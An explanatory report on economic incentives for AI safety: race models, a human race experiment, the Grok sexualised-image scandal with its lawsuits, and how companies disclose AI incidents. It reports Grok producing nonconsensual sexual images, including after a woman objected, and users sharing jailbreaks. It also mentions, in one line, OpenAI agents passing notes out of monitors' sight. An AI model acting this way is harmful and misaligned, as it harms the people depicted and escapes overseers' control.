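The order of the valuations doesn't match the order of the grades, but three companies are too few to show much. Even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. The prices are also hard to compare, because traders set Z.ai's value every day, while Musk was on both sides of the xAI merger and Liang was the largest buyer in DeepSeek's round. All three prices are older than the July 2026 grades, although investors could have looked at earlier editions of the index or at the companies' own documents.

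Anthropic and OpenAI have the best safety grades, and they don't lack money. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing capacity, as much as DeepSeek's entire October round. Before SpaceX's share sale, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to go public in the autumn, and Anthropic filed to do so on 26 October. According to Fortune, public shareholders will have almost no control under the terms in the filing. A trust whose trustees cannot directly own the company's stock elects most of the board, and the founders have a narrow majority of votes on nearly everything else. Shareholders who wanted faster releases therefore could not outvote them. If investors still buy the shares eagerly, that will show they accept rules that protect a cautious management, though Musk's investors also accept a powerful founder.

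The companies with the best safety grades are also among the richest, but this does not show that investors reward safety. Excellent models may explain both, because a developer that has them earns more money and can then afford more testers, longer system cards and outside evaluators. A better comparison would be between two companies with equally good models and similar sales, one careful and one careless, but no such pair exists among the rated companies.

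The deals in the news are also a biased sample, because they include only developers that raised money. Any start-ups that failed because investors disliked their safety record, or because they spent too long on testing, would be missing from a table of valuations.

### Whether investors want weak safety

There is little evidence that investors seek out developers because their safety is weak. That explanation best fits Venice, which offers weaker filters as part of its product, and fits Nous to some extent. But investors in both had other reasons to invest, such as profit, privacy and a new use for cryptocurrency. The largest sums went to companies that promised powerful models and had the chips or the sales to make the promise believable.

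It is harder to tell whether investors ignore weak safety or knowingly accept it. Those who accept it have considered how the model could be misused and decided that the expected profit is worth the risk, while those who ignore it never considered misuse. Both would make the same investment, so only private records of their deliberations could distinguish them. xAI's backers had at least read the news about Grok, so many of them probably accepted the risk knowingly. There is no public record of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's backers discussing safety.

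Investors who accept weak safety for the sake of growth may also be wrong about how much it helps. Tests cost little compared with what these developers raise, though the delay matters more. The biology benchmark run on GPT-5.2 Pro cost $6,000, less than a millionth of what xAI raised in January. But Moonshot's valuation rose by $30 billion in about three months, largely because of one model, and a company in that position may fear that a month of testing would let a competitor release something better first.

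## Does competition make firms spend too little on safety?

A developer that expects to lose customers during a month of testing has a reason to cut the tests short. Whether it then spends too little on safety depends on whether the public's losses count as well as its own. Even a company with no competitors can maximise its profit by spending far less on safety than the public would want.

### Costs that fall on other people

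Suppose a company is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that shuts down dozens of hospitals. The accident would cost the company $500 million and everyone else $9.5 billion. For $20 million, the company could run a test that would find the fault and let it fix the model. Its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $500 million, or $5 million, so it makes more money by skipping the test. The expected loss to society is $100 million, five times the price of the test. The company ignores most of that loss because it falls on others (an externality), and would do so even if the company had no competitors.

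Now suppose the law makes the company pay $3 billion of the damage. Its expected loss rises to $30 million, which is enough to justify a $20 million test. But if the test takes a month and a competitor meanwhile takes $30 million of the company's profit, the test costs the company $50 million, so the company skips it again. Society doesn't lose the $30 million, because the competitor earns it. Competition therefore makes testing more expensive for the company than for society.

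For the worst risks, the gap between private and public interests could be enormous, because a company that paid to reduce them would receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If AI posed such a risk over the next two decades, it could be worth spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to prevent it, provided the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even if future generations were given no weight. For the United States, 1 per cent would be roughly $300 billion a year. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill large numbers of people would arrive at a much smaller sum.

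### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams would themselves suffer from a disaster, and only the race makes them careless.

Each team has an ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

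A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose full safety, because it would gain nothing by taking a risk.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Suppose there are n teams and all of them have chosen safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes any victory more dangerous by ε, and the team wins one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain, se/µ, equals the cost, 1/n. This gives

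s = µ / (e × n),

or full safety if the result is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Adding three teams therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 per cent.

If every team knows every other team's ability, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut its safety enough to discourage the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so the danger is greater when the runner-up is close behind. With e at 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2.

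The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e set to 0.5. When µ is 5, differences in ability between teams matter much more than what a team can gain by cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5 | Five teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
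| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but five teams are safer than two when µ is 5 and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

Lower enmity either helps or does no harm. For example, if the winner had to share its profits, the losers would mind losing less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms that might make such an agreement.

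The model depends on several strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, each team chooses its safety level once, and safety always slows a team down. It also assumes that no customer prefers a safer product and that no team can see a rival speeding up and respond. In practice, AI companies release a new AI system every few months, and several make money at the same time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors from different assumptions. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI, because letting another firm get there first would be worse.

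### Businesses that buy AI

In most of the AI market, developers sell other businesses access to their models, and those businesses may want a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider and decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes. Finally, the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

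In this model, the firms pay for accidents. For instance, a travel agency's chatbot might damage the agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that prevents such mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from other agencies. Because those agencies lose out, the industry gains less than the agency does. Competing firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry.

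Armstrong and colleagues find that competition reduces safety because, in their model, a team has to give up speed to be safe. In Tsoy's model, being safe makes a firm more competitive, but more competition still doesn't always improve safety, because it also reduces profits and gives firms less reason to invest.

The AI provider has a weaker incentive than its customers to invest in safety training, because it pays for the training before it negotiates fees and the customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose $6 million of training would save the customers $10 million. If the provider can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it gets back $5 million and loses $1 million. The customers would be better off if they all agreed to pay more, but each negotiates separately and has no reason to pay for the others.

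Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only common errors that become rarer with more training data. The main results also leave out direct harm to consumers, so firms that invest more than the industry would like may still invest too little for the public. A travel agency has a good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice about refunds, but hardly any reason to pay the provider to test whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

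### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as formal models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race game in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players also earned points each round, 1 each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so the expected length was nine rounds.

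The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser kept the points from the rounds and did not risk a setback.

The table works out what one player, Anna, could expect from a nine-round race against Ben.

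| Choices in nine rounds | Steps, Anna and Ben | Anna's expected points, 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 9 and 9 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Anna unsafe once, Ben always safe | 9.5 and 9 | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Anna always unsafe, Ben always safe | 13.5 and 9 | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always unsafe | 13.5 and 13.5 | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
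| Anna always safe, Ben always unsafe | 9 and 13.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If Ben always plays safe, Anna can win with a single unsafe choice, which is well worth it for her even at the highest risk. If Ben always plays unsafe, Anna does slightly better by doing the same, although in the riskiest group she would then have a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Both players would do much better in that group if they could trust each other to play safe.

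Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. People who had taken more risks in a separate gambling task were also no more likely to play unsafe. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe more often than the other two groups.

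The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. After both players had played safe, those ahead were less likely than those behind to switch to unsafe play.

These findings are exploratory because the researchers chose the analyses after seeing that their predictions had failed. The result about race position was statistically significant in only one of two closely related analyses. The result about opponents held up better, but it weakened and narrowly missed significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. Part of the pattern may therefore come from differences between pairs rather than from players copying each other.

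Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. It also did not include an externality, because setbacks harmed nobody outside the game. The results give some reason to think that a developer will take more risks after seeing a competitor do so, but the players had two minutes for each round, whereas AI companies have boards, lawyers and months to decide.

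In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models as players and extended it to races with up to five companies. The effect of adding competitors depended on which model was playing. Some models could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the score, so their choices are poor evidence of how a company would reason.

### When rivals can slow down without a government

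Developers that choose a safety level only once can't respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei called for slower development, to find out whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without government intervention.

In the model, a safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn more and institutions prepare. The two firms can develop AI faster than the threshold rises. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

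Suppose a firm's profits grow at 100 per cent a year when it develops at full speed, but a rival at full speed reduces this by 50 points. If both firms race, their profits grow at 50 per cent a year. If safety advances at 80 per cent of full speed and both firms keep to that pace, their profits grow at 40 per cent. Racing therefore adds 10 points to each firm's growth. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant 5 per cent a year, the extra growth outweighs the risk for them, so they race.

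If the risk is above 10 per cent a year, both firms would prefer to slow down together. They can do so if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees its rival break away. But a firm that expects its rival to race anyway would lose 20 percentage points of its own growth by slowing to the speed of safety, so it keeps racing unless the risk is above 20 per cent. Between 10 and 20 per cent, the firms may therefore either race or slow down together, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 20 per cent, a permanent race from the threshold is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.

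Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to slow down. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of full speed, the two cut-off points would fall to 5 and 10 per cent, because firms would give up less growth while waiting for safety to advance. Patient firms are also more willing to wait if the danger grows as they move further above the threshold. But if they are already far above it, they may have to give up so much by waiting that they race anyway.

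Secrecy makes slowing down harder. If a firm can hide its internal models for six months, it can race for that long before its rival responds. If the rival keeps to a safe pace that is 80 per cent of full speed, the firm gains a lead worth about five weeks of full-speed development. In the range where both racing and pacing are possible, firms can keep to a slower pace only if the delay before a rival responds is short enough. Outside evaluators working inside a company, such as those OpenAI has begun to admit, could shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous, because a leader who knows that a rival is close cuts back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because the firms in their model can use the information to punish a rival that speeds up.

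This helps voluntary coordination only if the firms themselves face a large enough risk. In the example, they would race at a risk of 9 per cent a year, which gives a 59 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. The model also assumes that safety progress happens by itself, so it explains when firms would wait for safety research but not whether they would pay for it.

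### How much faster might a race be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much competition could speed up development in a scenario that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that reaches the end point earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

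| Situation | Time to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under one rule that maximises their joint value | 69 months | 6% |

Three labs under a common rule would accept another month of delay if it reduced the total hazard, roughly the risk added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. If the three labs were racing, each would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other labs, and the remaining 7.5 from the wish to win the prize.

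Gan's figures also suggest that one careful lab can reduce the risk only partly. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 would also have a limited effect, because the racing labs would respond by developing faster. The risk would fall only to 54 per cent.

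Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of what AI companies are doing. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for research, then set the strength of competition so that the model gave this result. The calculation therefore isn't evidence that competition is this strong.

The share of the added risk attributed to the contest also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates about 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab take full account of the danger it creates, removing the contest eliminates only 39 per cent. The average is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. When that risk is below about 12 per cent, no contest,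 however strong, can produce the race that Gan assumed.

In the model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, the labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would suffer from all the danger its own research created. This result may appeal to supporters of open release, but developers of open-weight models share much less. They usually publish a finished model and keep their current research to themselves, so they can still gain by being first.

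### When safety helps to sell a product

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give three commercial reasons for safety research. It can improve a company's reputation with customers and potential staff, help the company comply with regulations, and make its products more useful.

The best example of safety research that also improves a product is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at following instructions, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. A company that wanted only to sell more subscriptions would still have paid for this research.

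Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about improving human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model. Only two were about designing systems that are safe from the start, and one was about building deliberately deceptive models to study them. None was specifically about the dangers of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies' incentives to study these last three subjects to grow much.

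This fits the idea that companies pay for the safety research that improves their products and neglect the rest. The evidence is limited, because companies don't publish everything and counting papers gives minor and major ones equal weight. The gap in research on interacting systems looks more serious now, because OpenAI's agents spent months passing notes to one another in 2026 without the company's monitoring flagging them.

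A developer that neglects safety can also lose customers, but only if they find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which people may discover a team's unsafe practices, and nobody then adopts its product. Suppose two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Against a safe rival, an unsafe team would get 60 per cent of the market, instead of the 50 per cent it would get if it were safe too. It would lose this advantage, on average, if the chance of discovery were above about 17 per cent, or somewhat higher if safety also costs money. The chance of discovery may be much lower than that when a company publishes no test results.

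Business customers can be more demanding than individuals because they have more to lose. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise its clients may ask for test results before it signs a contract, and it can afford a more reliable model. A developer may therefore win customers by testing more. But the bank will mostly want to know about errors that could hurt it. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a criminal attack a water company.

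A large catastrophe would ruin the developer's reputation too, so even a selfish company has some reason to prevent one. Its incentive is still too small, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage stands to lose at most a twentieth of that amount.

Commercial pressure is therefore likely to make companies work on faults that their customers notice, such as false answers or rude replies, but it can't be relied on to make them do enough to prevent rare disasters that mostly hurt other people.

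### From models to real companies

None of these models uses data on how much AI companies spend on safety or how their spending changes when a competitor appears. Each model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption about how safety affects a product, and real safety work varies too much to fit any one model. For example, a month of expert red-teaming delays a launch, while training a chatbot to give fewer wrong answers can help sell it.

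The models also treat a company as one person with one aim. Real developers have founders with strong views and employees who may resign in protest. These people can value safety for its own sake, or take the danger less seriously than the modeller does. Delaney and colleagues left such values out of their analysis, partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grew.

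Competition also doesn't determine how much a company tests. Anthropic and xAI face similar competition, which may push both to test less, but Anthropic still tests much more widely.

The clearest sign that real developers respond to competition is in their own policies. OpenAI's clause on relaxing its safeguards and Anthropic's case for a weaker pause pledge both refer to what less careful companies might do. These policies resemble the behaviour of the players who became less careful after their opponents did. But a company that wants to spend less on safety for other reasons can also blame its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether competition is the real reason.

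## Do developers pay for releases that go wrong?

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused would have good reason to test them, even with a competitor close behind. In the earlier example of a fault that could shut down hospitals, paying in full would raise the company's expected loss to $100 million, twice what the test would cost it in a race. How much of the harm real developers pay for depends on whether victims or a regulator can prove a case against them. The clearest recent test case is xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced huge numbers of sexual images of real people around January 2026.

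### How many images Grok made

xAI promoted Grok as willing to do what other chatbots refuse. It offered a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice, both with fewer filters than usual. In December 2025 it gave all users tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, could then reply to a photograph with a few words asking Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok posted the result in public.

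One of the targets was Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She told Fortune that she had replied to Grok, saying she did not consent. According to her account in Hinchliffe's article, Grok acknowledged this and then produced more explicit images.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, also counted images of men and children. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million.

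The centre also estimated that 23,338 of the images were sexualised pictures of children. That estimate is based on about 101 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Consent is a larger source of uncertainty. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the centre did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so the 3 million may include pictures of adults who had agreed to them.

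Musk said he knew of "literally zero" pictures by Grok that showed naked minors, according to The Jerusalem Post. The centre counted sexualised pictures, which need not show nudity, so both his statement and its estimate could be true. The exact number of victims is unknown, but two separate counts in the millions leave little doubt that the scale was large.

### What xAI changed

X first put the responsibility on users, warning through its safety account in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. On 8 and 9 January, X limited the image feature to paying customers, and on 14 January it added further restrictions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported afterwards that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in pictures.

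Virginia, which is suing Musk's companies, argues that the paywall did not stop the images and "simply made that generation profitable". It also alleges that X misled the public in January about what it had fixed, and that the companies were slow to block jailbreaks that users were trading openly.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. In July it sued a user whom it accused of turning ordinary photographs into sexual images of children, as Maruf reports in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*.

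People who request such images deserve punishment, as the company says, but Grok made the pictures and, on X, published them. The restrictions in January showed that the company could limit the feature when it chose to. It also kept a permissive policy for adult content. Musk said in March that Grok's image tool would allow anything an R-rated film may show, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Such a rule can protect people who haven't consented only if the software can tell real people from invented ones and adults from children.

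In September 2026 SpaceX announced Grok 4.7 with new safeguards. According to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the company said the model had set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and hacking. These are worthwhile improvements if the results are right, but SpaceX reported the results itself, and neither test concerns images. The AI Safety Index can't be used to check these improvements because its reviewers graded xAI on the older Grok 4.1.

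An outside evaluator could test the image safeguards fairly cheaply, using photographs supplied by adult volunteers who agree to the test in advance. On X, in the Grok app and on the website, the evaluator would ask Grok to undress the volunteers, first with plain requests and then with jailbreaks that users share. Testing the safeguards that protect children needs more care, because a successful attempt would create an illegal image.

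### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted quickly, but many of their actions were demands or investigations. The table lists the main ones.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Action | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | January | Temporary bans on Grok | Loss of access to the market |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | January | Investigation of X | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
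| California's attorney general | 14 and 16 January | Investigation, then a letter ordering xAI to stop | An end to the images |
| 35 attorneys general | 23 January | Joint letter to xAI | An end to the images and removal of existing ones |
| City of Baltimore | 24 March | Lawsuit | Claim under consumer-protection law |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November | Separate lawsuits | In Virginia, $2,500 for each wilful violation and surrender of the gains; Oregon's request is similar |
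| New Mexico | 1 December | Lawsuit | $5,000 for each wilful violation and surrender of profits |
| European Commission | Still open on 3 December | Investigation under the Digital Services Act | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Canada and Brazil also opened investigations. French prosecutors summoned Musk in April to question him about several matters, including alleged complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not appear. St. Clair had already sued xAI on 15 January, according to Complex. Another woman alleged in a California federal court that xAI had advertised and made money from sexual deepfakes, as Curley (2026) reports in *Musk's AI Co. Sued Over Explicit, Nonconsensual Deepfakes*.

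New Mexico's complaint goes further than most because it names Musk personally and alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state also accuses xAI of training Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said technology companies can't give a product to millions of people and then deny responsibility for the harm it predictably causes.

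A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, also alleges that the company ignored warnings. He left in September 2025, two months after xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. In June 2026, days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, Kim claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. His main worry was that Grok would incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He left before the flood of images, so his case is more about the company's general attitude to safety than about that failure.

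These are all allegations. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately removed safeguards to attract users, and New Mexico alleges that they knew what would happen. The states will probably need internal messages to prove either claim, and a court can order a company to hand those over. The complaints are also less independent of one another than they seem, because Virginia and Oregon relied heavily on newspaper investigations.

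Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the lawsuits. SpaceX has described the Spicy and Unhinged modes to investors. xAI had also published standing instructions, which Virginia quotes, telling Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. A company that wanted to prevent sexual images of children would be unlikely to choose that wording for an image tool.

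X's own risk reports are also public. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their services' risks every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the law required X to assess Grok because the chatbot was either part of X or closely enough related to it. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

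The European investigation could take a long time. The Commission has fined X once under the same law, €120 million in late 2025, after a two-year investigation into misleading blue checkmarks and other breaches unrelated to Grok. X is challenging that fine in court with US government support (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Meanwhile, an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs a new ban more than it needs to enforce the law it already had.

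### The cost so far

When SpaceX bought xAI, it took on xAI's legal problems. In the prospectus it had to publish before selling shares to the public, SpaceX warned that xAI's Spicy and Unhinged modes could lead to investigations, lawsuits, a backlash from advertisers and limits on where it could sell its products. It also disclosed that it already faced investigations and proposed class actions over sexual images of minors.

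According to the prospectus, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for expected legal losses as of December 2025. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that some of this could relate to Grok's images, while the rest covers other disputes. The table compares the full sum with the company's finances, so it overstates what SpaceX expected to pay for Grok.

| Compared with | Amount | $530 million as a share of it |
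|---|---|---|
| Money xAI raised in January 2026 | $20 billion | 2.7% |
| SpaceX's revenue in 2025 | $18.67 billion | 2.8% |
| Loss of SpaceX's AI segment in 2025 | $6.4 billion | 8.3% |
| Revenue of the AI segment in the first quarter of 2026 | $818 million | 65% |

The segment's loss figure comes from *SpaceX's IPO filing* (Morningstar). The last row shows that such a bill would have badly hurt a start-up living on its own sales. xAI could absorb the cost because it had investors and then a rich parent company. Even if the entire reserve were for Grok and went to the people in the pictures, it would come to about $177 for each of the 3 million images.

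By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy, deepfake, content-moderation and patent disputes among the company's legal problems. A reserve can shrink because the company has paid some claims or expects to lose less, so the fall doesn't show that the danger from Grok has passed. Companies also set money aside only for probable losses that they can estimate. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sued after August, and the reserve could grow again.

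The penalties will depend heavily on how courts count violations. New Mexico alleges that Grok made "dozens" of sexual images of its residents. If a court counted 50 images at $5,000 each, the penalty would be $250,000, a trivial amount for SpaceX. But if a court in Virginia counted 400,000 violations at $2,500 each, perhaps one for each user whom the companies had misled, the penalty would be $1 billion.

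Fines based on revenue could be even larger. If regulators counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion in the EU and $1.9 billion in Britain. The maximum would be much lower if they counted only X's revenue, and regulators rarely impose it. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October.

There is little sign that customers have punished the company. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX's revenue rose by 92 per cent to $7.81 billion in the second quarter, with sharp growth in its AI division. Renting computing capacity to Anthropic may account for much of that growth. By early August the shares had fallen below their initial price of $135, but investors were mainly waiting to see whether Musk could deliver advances in AI.

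The costs SpaceX has disclosed so far are small compared with the money xAI raised during the scandal. An investor who backed xAI in January could reasonably have expected costs of this size and invested anyway. That could change, because the most expensive cases are still open. A billion-dollar penalty would give investors in the next such company more reason to ask about its safeguards.

### Which incidents reach investors' documents

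The Grok case received far more attention than most failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison by studying whether harm from AI appears in the documents that companies file with the US securities regulator. These companies must by law disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, so if AI incidents regularly cost them a lot of money, their filings should warn of such incidents.

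The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, false information and weak security. For each incident, they checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it afterwards warned of it in its next regular filing or reported the incident directly. They could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents.

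| Warned before the incident | Disclosed afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but neither filing mentioned a risk of that kind.

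Across the sample, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm mainly when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated may be able to sue, but no individual can sue over a decline in the quality of public debate. SpaceX's warning fits this explanation, since the people in Grok's images are identifiable and some had already gone to court.

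A company's size may also affect which risks it discloses. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72, even though these incidents harmed the companies themselves. A loss that would ruin a start-up may be too small for Amazon's investors to care about, so a missing warning is weak evidence that an incident cost the company nothing.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no warning in company filings, before or after, fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies reported the incident itself in only 1.7 per cent of cases, and in about 1 per cent they revised a warning to mention the product or harm involved. Investors therefore usually read that chatbots can cause harm without learning that the company's own chatbot has already done so.

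The study's standard is lenient, because a general sentence about AI can count as a warning. Two coders examined 94 apparent matches and agreed that 89 described the harm that occurred. Language models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on the samples the researchers checked. The databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that no journalist covered.

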